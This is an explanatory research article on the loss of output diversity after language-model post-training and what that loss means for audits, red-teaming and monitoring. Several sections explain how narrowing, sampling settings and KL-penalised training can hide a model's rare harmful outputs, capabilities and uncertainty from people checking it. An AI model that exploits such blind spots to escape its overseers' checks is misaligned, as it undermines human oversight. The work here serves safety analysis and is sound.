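# Loss of Output Diversity After Post-Training and Its Consequences for AI Oversight

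## What is output diversity collapse, and why would it matter to people who check AI systems?

Output diversity collapse is the fall in variety among a language model's answers after the training that turns it into an assistant. Developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text, and this model will continue the same prompt in many different ways. Post-training is all the training after that, and the finished model tends to give much the same answer every time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses this term. The older name is mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of outputs that say or do essentially the same thing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses the term distribution collapse.

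Output diversity collapse matters for safety because people check AI systems mostly by sampling answers and reading them. If the answers vary less, a checker may learn either more or less about the model from the same number of answers.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

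P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_N | x, y₁ … y_N₋₁)

A model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and the user sees one draw from it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes generating an answer as walking down a tree that forks at each token and has a complete answer at the end of each path.

The draw also depends on settings outside the model. The model gives each token i a raw score uᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with a setting called temperature, t:

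pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/t)

At temperature 1, the program samples tokens using the model's own probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 99% and 1%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives each prompt a single answer.

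Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With four tokens at 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and p set to 0.9, the first three are kept and the fourth can no longer occur. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) because the models of the time wrote repetitive loops when the program searched for the most probable text, and incoherent text when it sampled freely. They traced the incoherence to tens of thousands of tokens that were each unlikely but together came up too often. The method also affects safety testing, because an output that is rare under one sampling setting can be impossible under another.

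### The stages of post-training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe the standard sequence. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example answers. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The whole procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kirk and colleagues used this reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

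R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(new model ‖ SFT model)

RM is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the last term penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting point. The constant β, which they set at 0.05, controls the strength of this penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO and RLHF are both forms of preference tuning. Many current recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Karouzos and colleagues studied two lines of Olmo 3 models that went through SFT, DPO and then this kind of reinforcement learning. The two lines ended with 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity in meaning. Olmo 3 models that had only the reinforcement learning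 kept about 93%.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, it is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, in units called nats. If a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, its entropy is 0.69 nats. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.33 nats, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.06. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 2, 1.4 and 1.06 respectively.

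Yang and colleagues apply the same conversion to whole answers. They average the entropy over an answer's tokens and exponentiate the result to get the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. In their tests, post-training typically cut this number by a factor of two to five.

However, rare events barely affect entropy. An outcome with a probability of one in a million adds about 0.00001 nats, so two models can have nearly the same entropy even if only one of them ever produces that outcome. Safety researchers use the word "tail" for such outputs, or prompts, which are individually very improbable but matter at large scale.

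### Tokens, answers, prompts and models

A model can lose one kind of variety and keep another. The branching factor measures variety among next tokens, which can differ from variety among finished answers because a model may word a single idea in many ways. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore distinguishes the two, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

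Kirk and colleagues measured the diversity of finished answers by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They averaged the diversity within each set of 16 to get diversity per prompt, then took one answer from each set to compute diversity across prompts. The two can differ, because a model could give the same answer word for word each time it gets a particular prompt and still answer different prompts quite differently. Diversity per prompt affects how much a tester gains by asking again, while diversity across prompts affects whether a finding from one prompt is likely to carry over to the next.

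Different models can also resemble one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models, and report a great deal of both. Similarity between models is the greater problem for a checker who uses a second model to get an independent opinion. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and report that most answers used a river and the rest a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. About 80% of answers mentioned a river, but the rest were dozens of rarer comparisons that did not form a second cluster. They also object that similarity scores mean little without a baseline, because 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the threshold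 that Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Both papers found that answers were concentrated, but whether many rarer answers also remain makes a large difference to anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

### What audits, red-teaming and monitoring need from samples

An audit is a systematic examination of how a model behaves, including in ways nobody specified in advance. The auditor needs samples that represent the model's whole distribution of outputs. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red-teamer cares about the worst case rather than typical answers, so one reproducible failure is enough. Red-teamers also use language models to write their attacks, a task that Kirk and colleagues say needs varied output. Monitoring means checking a model's outputs or reasoning while the model is in use. A monitor usually has to judge a single output,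 although some monitors ask the model again and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning.

If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in a thousand draws, the per-prompt harm probability is one in a thousand. An auditor who draws a single answer will record the prompt as safe 999 times in a thousand. A red-teamer will look for a rewording that raises the probability to one in two. If users send the prompt a million times, the monitor will have about a thousand harmful answers to catch.

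People who check AI systems cannot tell from routine quality scores that a model's outputs have become less diverse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of a collapsed model can score well on its own, and that the loss shows only when someone compares many outputs.

### The forum debate of 2022 and 2023

The phrase "mode collapse" caught on for language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous janus at the AI safety company Conjecture, though a few papers had already recorded less varied output after reinforcement learning. Janus compared davinci, an early OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there was no one answer, even at temperature 1. It often gave its chosen token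 a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Text-davinci-002 was probably trained from a different base model, code-davinci-002, so this was not an exact before-and-after comparison, but janus found that code-davinci-002's random numbers were very similar to davinci's.

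Raising the temperature did not restore the lost variety. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a setting of 1.4 changed little and a setting of 1.9 produced incoherent text. Janus also edited answers halfway through and let the model continue, and the model often returned to the same closing sentence, an endpoint Janus called an attractor. The effect did not appear with every prompt. When a prompt imitated a Python programming session, the same model produced a fairly even spread of random numbers.

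The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Later that month, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. A commenter then relayed OpenAI's description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that human labellers had given top marks. RLHF may still have had an indirect effect, because the top-rated answers came from a mix of earlier models. If RLHF had shaped some of those models, fine-tuning on their answers may have passed on their tendencies.

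In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. They tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found no fixation on 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other models. They attributed this to RLHF's KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point and which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks.

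The evidence was limited. All four prompts asked for a random number, and two of them imitated a computer console, a format in which janus had already found little collapse. The researchers added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published just afterwards, did show lower entropy after RLHF. One commenter objected to the measure itself, citing an anecdote that janus had passed on from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once over-trained a model to write positive text, and its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such stories might look as unpredictable as any others when measured token by token.

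Controlled experiments have since replaced these comparisons of commercial models, whose training histories are partly secret. Kirk and colleagues found less diversity after RLHF than after SFT. In the two Olmo 3 lines that went through every stage, Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity fell most, on average, at SFT, and that the size of the drop at each stage varied with the training data.

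### More predictable, or better hidden?

People draw opposite conclusions from the loss of output diversity, depending on whether they look at the answers a model usually gives or the ones it now rarely gives.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, gave a reason to welcome it. They proposed using a language model as a predictor of the world, for example by having it predict what a trustworthy human researcher would write. The danger is that it produces something no human would write, such as the output of a hostile AI. In the chapter *Interactions with other approaches* they observe that pretraining and RLHF penalise opposite errors. An invented case with three possible answers shows how:

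| Answer | Humans | Spread-out model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 50% | 45% | almost 100% |
| B | about 50% | 45% | one in a million |
| C | one in a million | 10% | one in a million |

Pretraining penalises KL(humans ‖ model), which is large when the model gives low probability to things people say. The spread-out model scores 0.11 nats on this measure and the narrow one 6.2, so pretraining favours the spread-out model, even though a tenth of its output is something practically nobody would write. RLHF is closer to penalising KL(model ‖ humans), which is large when the model produces things people would not say. The spread-out model scores 1.06 nats and the narrow one 0.69, so this measure favours the narrow one, which has lost answer B but almost never gives C. Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that, for someone who wants predictions of humans, mode collapse "might even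 be a desirable property".

Their argument depends on using human approval as a stand-in for how likely a human would be to write the text, but raters may well approve of text that nobody would write. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF or has become an agent that pursues reward. They took the collapse as a hint that RLHF models might differ from pretrained ones in other, more troublesome ways.

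If an AI assistant nearly always does the same thing, people checking it can hope to learn what it does from a few samples. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) offers some support for this. When RLHF models continued their own text, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. Their predictions were not this concentrated on text by other writers, so the models may be less predictable when given an unusual prompt.

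Narrowing might instead hide what a model can still do. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse as a concentration of probability rather than the removal of outputs, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities generally leaves every token some chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. They narrowed a base model's output in a similar way just by starting its answer with a few words in an assistant's style. Experiments are needed to find out whether harmful outputs persist in this way, but janus's random numbers show how harmless ones can. Sampling text-davinci-002 only through ordinary questions would have suggested that it could not choose evenly between numbers, but with the Python prompt it very nearly did.

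Narrowing can also hide doubt. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. It does better to answer "probably" every time than to answer "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. But if training narrows the assistant's answers to a plain "yes" every time, a checker who asks repeatedly will see no sign that it is only 90% sure.

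## How much diversity does post-training remove, and at which stage?

In the most detailed study so far, post-training removed about two thirds of the variety in meaning among a model's answers to the same prompt. That figure comes from one family of models and depends heavily on the measure. Answers can make the same point in very different words or contradict each other in nearly the same words, so researchers usually report several measures together.

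### Four measures of variety

Distinct n-grams measure variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the simplest version of the measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set of answers by the total number. Longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance, so researchers often use a corrected version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, or EAD. If the answers contain T n-grams, of which U are different, and the vocabulary has V entries, then:

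EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

The denominator is the expected number of distinct entries in T random draws from the vocabulary. Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. both average the result over n-grams of one to five tokens.

Embedding distance measures variety in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of answers. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated.

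Another measure uses a classifier to estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability that one implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. The score is one minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. Answers that imply each other score near 0, answers with no logical relation score near 1, and a score above 1 means that contradiction is more probable than implication on average.

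The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of modes. It starts from a table of the similarities between all K answers, divides the table by K and computes its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score converts entropy to an effective number of options as before, this time for clusters of answers. If a model gives 16 identical answers, the score is 1. If eight answers make one point and eight make an unrelated point, it is 2. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, it is only 1.26. Karouzos and colleagues calculated the Vendi score from the same embeddings as their embedding distance, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation.

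### Early studies blamed different stages

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. Compared with SFT, RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post. Variety across summaries of different posts fell much less. The measure of contradiction between summaries showed no meaningful difference in either case. They also had the reward model pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. The chosen summaries were about as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, or more so, which suggests that the reward model alone did not cause the loss.

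They then strengthened the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its SFT version. Diversity per prompt fell further, and so did performance. If the penalty protected diversity, as the Conjecture researchers had supposed, diversity should have risen.

Their evidence has two important gaps. They found no meaningful difference in diversity among models that follow general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts and RLHF models write longer answers. Their comparison also started from the SFT model, so they could not measure how much diversity SFT had removed from the base model.

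Other researchers found the main loss at other stages. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* traced it to SFT in reasoning tasks. As SFT continued, models solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within several attempts, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse the decline. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* located the loss in creative tasks at the reward-based step, while Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in story writing at DPO. These studies used different models, tasks and training data, so they cannot show whether the method or the data mattered more.

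### The losses in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues could examine this more closely because the developers of Olmo 3 published its training data and the model as it stood after each stage. They tested 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model:

- **Think** learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
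- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT data came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** had only reinforcement learning, applied directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in the tasks they were rewarded for or in the length of training.

The 15 tasks covered summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions about values. For most tasks, the researchers used 500 prompts and sampled 16 answers to each, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so the results describe only final answers. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

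| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss came at SFT, and DPO removed little more. Instruct lost less than Think at SFT and much more at DPO. These are averages, and the results varied widely between tasks. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what a program does, Instruct's loss at DPO was equal to 63% of the base model's diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO added 21 percentage points to Instruct's diversity and reinforcement learning then removed 37.

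Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine at which stage the loss occurs. They suspect that two related teacher models gave Think a narrow range of answers to imitate. Their comparison cannot prove this, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. Much of the diversity had already gone by then, and Instruct regained a median of 40% of what Think had lost. Instruct's smaller SFT loss in the table is therefore the net result of two rounds of training.

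A later experiment gives more direct evidence that the data matter. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares Olmo 3 7B models trained on either diverse or similar SFT examples from the same pool, then put through the same reinforcement learning recipe. On types of problem absent from SFT, the model trained on diverse examples solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts. It solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other solved. These results show that the effects of SFT data selection can persist through reinforcement learning, although they measure how many problems a model can solve rather than how varied its text is.

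*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a different pattern in OLMo-2 7B, from the generation before Olmo 3. Diversity fell at every stage from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. The paper measured diversity by how hard each new answer was for a language model to predict after reading the earlier ones. The effect of reinforcement learning also varies. In Olmo 3, it slightly raised diversity in Think and lowered it in Instruct. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that in a GSM8K experiment with three random seeds, GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, narrowed the range of a model's answers, while two versions of fine-tuning on the model's own outputs widened it.

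The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity but performed worse than Instruct and Think, so the result doesn't show that a developer can keep nearly all of a model's diversity without losing performance. The RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. In creative writing, a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's 97% of the time. RL-Zero may have kept the base model's variety largely because its training changed the model little outside the rewarded tasks.

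### Varied wording, similar meaning

Across the 15 tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective modes to about 1.8. Creative writing started with the most variety and fell from 6.9 modes to 2.6 in both lines. On GSM8K, Think fell from 2.1 modes to 1.3, so 16 answers varied little more in meaning than a single answer would.

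Think's answers scored as more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. In creative writing, its EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The scores moved in the same directions on questions about values. Part of the rise in EAD may come from repetition within the base model's answers, since EAD pools the n-grams from all 16 answers and a looping answer would lower the base model's score. *I've Seen How This Goes* reports a different result for OLMo-2 answers of matched length, with variety in both wording and meaning falling.

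Answers with similar embeddings may still contradict each other. Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. The embedding distance between Think's answers was 78% lower than the base model's, but Think's contradiction score stayed slightly above 1, while Instruct's fell to 0.95. The researchers could not tell whether Think's answers reflected several points of view or were inconsistent. Either way, an auditor who relied on embeddings alone could overestimate how uniform the answers were.

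*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also reports a loss of diversity, using a simpler test. The test involves asking models for stories that begin "Once upon a time", labelling features such as the setting, and calculating the entropy of the labels. Instruction-tuned models had much lower entropy than their base models. In most comparisons, larger tuned models were less varied than smaller ones, so the problem may not disappear as models grow.

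### Is the loss in the model or in the format?

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think's answers were narrow because it writes out its reasoning first. They started each reply with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that training had built the loss into the model itself.

Their own figures support this for most tasks but not for summarisation. On GSM8K, embedding distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without. On the Reddit summaries, removing reasoning doubled it from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose on two sets of news articles. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply. A judge model preferred Think's Reddit summaries to human references 38% of the time with reasoning, but only 12.5% without. The extra variety may therefore have come largely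 from worse summaries. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points without any gain in variety.

Chat models receive each prompt inside a template, with special markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues report that these markers significantly restrict a model's outputs in tasks such as story completion, and that answers remain similar even at high temperatures. Training could still be the cause, because it may teach the model to narrow its answers whenever it sees the template. An auditor who tests only through the normal chat interface may therefore see less variety than the model can produce.

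### Narrowing at the first few tokens

Yang and colleagues compared the token-level diversity of base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, sampling 50 answers per prompt on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories. The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, was two to five times lower overall after post-training. The gap was widest at the beginning of an answer, where in some cases the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2 (from 2.5 to 0.18 nats of entropy per token). Later tokens depend on these early ones, so a model that nearly always opens with the same phrase rarely reaches the answers that would follow a different opening.

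The branching factor usually declined as an answer grew longer, in both base and post-trained models. Inserting unexpected text partway through could raise it again. Yang and colleagues argue that sampling settings have little effect on post-trained models because the branching factor is so low that truncation has few plausible alternatives to remove.

Even so, a low branching factor allows many different texts. If it stayed at 1.2 for 100 tokens, the effective number of continuations would be 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, though most might express the same idea in slightly different words.

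### How much of the lost variety was errors?

Some loss of diversity is an improvement. A base model that gives ten different wrong answers to a sum has more diversity than a model that always gives the right one. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of errors from other losses of diversity on six tasks where a program could check the answers. They measured embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct answers, post-training has removed more than errors.

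The table applies this to the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers: base to Instruct | Correct answers: base to Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format rules) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
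| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The text of the study gives somewhat different shares: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The exact split is therefore uncertain, especially for MBPP, but IFEval has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest in both versions. IFEval's high share makes sense because an answer counts as correct there if it obeys rules about its form. Correct answers can vary widely in content, and post-training removed much of that variety.

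The correct-only figures also compare different sets of problems. A problem counts toward a model's figure only if that model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts, and the base model solved just 14% of HumanEval problems even once. Its correct answers probably came from easier problems, which may allow less variety.

### Majority voting

Majority voting draws several answers to a question and accepts the most common one. It catches mistakes well when wrong answers differ and right answers agree. With 16 answers per question, voting raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but it raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, to 93.4%.

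Think had little room to improve on GSM8K, so comparing equally accurate models is more informative. On the algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think without its reasoning both scored about 49% on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think. However, collapsed models can gain more than this from voting, which raised Think's accuracy on CRUXEval from 15.8% to 29.4%.

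Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to diversity collapse, which makes a model settle confidently on the misconception. But voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, while Think's fell from 8.6% to 6.9% and Instruct's barely changed. Voting fails whenever a model's most common answer is wrong, which can happen without diversity collapse.

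In 16 attempts per question, the base model answered 28.5% of TruthfulQA questions correctly at least once, compared with about 19% for the final Think and Instruct models. This drop is a clearer sign of lost variety on TruthfulQA. Someone reading all 16 answers from a final model would therefore have had fewer chances to notice that the usual answer was wrong.

### The case that little of value disappears

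*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that post-training mostly removes poor answers and combines the good ones in a single response. The study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers overlapped in wording about twice as much as the base model's, but were also more than ten times as long. The base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides.

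Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how fully each chat answer covered the content of the base model's answers, to check whether information had been lost, and how helpful the base answers were. When a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, the base answer was usually unhelpful. They conclude that the variety once spread across several answers now appears within a single answer.

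This is good evidence that ordinary users lose little useful information on such questions. It is weaker evidence that auditors lose little, because the unhelpful answers Lake and colleagues set aside may include behaviour an auditor wants to find. The study also confirms some loss of diversity, since the chat model's position varied less across repeated answers to the same question. Karouzos and colleagues think each view is partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

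In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) instead count only variety among answers that are good enough to use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if they produced different results on at least one input. Comparing results avoids the need for embeddings, which may register a change of style as a change of meaning.

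By this measure, post-trained models were more diverse than base models, and preference-tuned models were more diverse than SFT models. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations above SFT models on variety among valid programs, but about 2.3 below them on a commonly used embedding measure. In creative writing, where a judge model rated quality, preference-tuned models were again more diverse when quality was taken into account.

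An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and 9 of those do different things. A preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs, of which 14 do different things. The second model produces more distinct valid programs, although half of its valid programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to produce more distinct ones overall.

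Whether a diversity measure accounts for quality may also explain a disagreement about model size. Shypula and colleagues found that larger models were generally more diverse when the measure accounted for quality, while *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports less variety in the stories of larger tuned models. When Shypula and colleagues ignored quality in creative writing, larger models also scored slightly lower on diversity.

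### None of these studies measured rare harmful outputs

The studies define quality as accuracy, helpfulness, working code or the preference of a judge. None measured how often a model gave harmful answers before and after post-training. Shypula and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that could lead to sensitive or inappropriate stories. The rate of harmful answers could therefore have fallen, risen or stayed the same when diversity fell from 3.4 modes to 1.8.

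The sample sizes would also have hidden most rare behaviour. If a model answers a prompt harmfully one time in a thousand, 16 draws have only a 1.6% chance of including a harmful answer. Drawing more samples would not make the usual diversity measures sensitive to such rare answers. For 999 identical answers and one unrelated answer, the Vendi score would be about 1.008, compared with 1 if all the answers were identical.

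Sampling settings can remove rare outputs before anyone measures them. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives one token a 99% probability and another, which begins a harmful answer, 1%. At the temperature of 0.6 that Karouzos and colleagues used, the second token's probability drops to about one in 2,100. Top-p truncation at 0.95 then removes it, because the first token alone exceeds the threshold. Yang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, but they truncated at 0.9 and calculated entropy from the tokens that remained. Their truncation would also have removed this harmful answer, even though the model could still produce it.

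## Why does post-training concentrate a model's outputs, and can it delete an output entirely?

Reward-based training concentrates a model's outputs because it turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. In theory, it can make a harmful answer extremely rare but never impossible. Real training often departs from the theory, and sampling settings can remove answers to which the model still assigns some probability.

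### The best possible result of training with a KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues' version of RLHF rewards a model for good answers and penalises it for drifting away from its starting point. There is an exact formula for the model that best balances these two aims. Let P₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model, known as the reference model, gives answer y to prompt x. P(y | x) is the same probability in the new model, and r(x, y) is the reward for the answer. Training tries to maximize

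J(P) = Σ P(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(P ‖ P₀)

The sum runs over all possible answers, so the first term is the average reward. As before, β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

P*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of P₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

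The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln(P*(y | x)/P₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). Substituting this into J(P) cancels P₀ and leaves an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

J(P) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(P ‖ P*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when P equals P*.

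Suppose developers apply this training to a base model that answers a certain kind of request harmfully 5% of the time. Harmful answers earn a reward 1 lower than all other answers, and β is 0.1. Relative to the others, the harmful answers' probability shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/0.1), or about 0.000045:

New harm probability = (0.05 × 0.000045) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.000045) ≈ 0.0000024

Harmful answers are now about 21,000 times rarer, at 2.4 in a million. The model would still give about 2,400 of them in a billion such requests.

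The outcome depends on the difference in reward divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table varies β and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| β | Harmful answers per billion requests |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7.1 million |
| 0.2 | about 350,000 |
| 0.1 | about 2,400 |
| 0.05 | about 0.1 |

These figures assume that the reward model scores every harmful answer below the acceptable ones. Suppose it instead scores one in a hundred harmful answers as highly as acceptable ones. Those answers made up 0.05% of the base model's output and would keep roughly that share, so the new model would give about 530,000 harmful answers per billion requests. Lowering β would barely reduce that number.

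### Small differences in reward

The formula also shows what happens to two acceptable answers, A and B. Z(x) cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

P*(A)/P*(B) = P₀(A)/P₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the base model gives A and B equally often and β is again 0.1. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, A has 73% of their combined probability after training. A difference of 0.3 gives it 95%, and a difference of 0.5 gives it 99.3%. A reward model could produce such gaps from differences in length or tone that few users would care about. The exponential factor that makes harmful answers rare also reduces variety among good ones.

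*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that collapse is the correct solution to the problem developers set, and would occur even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. The paper describes a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as probable as another that was initially just as probable.

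In one simulation, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the less familiar one had a reward of 1.0. The best possible model was more likely to give the familiar answer when β was 0.15 and the higher-reward answer when β was 0.10. The two were equally likely only when β was about 0.132. When answers have unequal rewards, a model may therefore give a varied mix of them only within a narrow range of values of β.

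Equal rewards do not restore variety either. If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities do not change. A correct answer that was one-ninth as likely as another stays one-ninth as likely, whatever the value of β. *SAGE* (2026) similarly explains that training does little to explore answers that were already rare, because it multiplies the reference model's probabilities.

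GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up printing only one number. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. The formula cannot fully explain this result. Under the formula, the model would have kept printing 1s and 2s in their original proportions, so something else in the training process must have added to the collapse.

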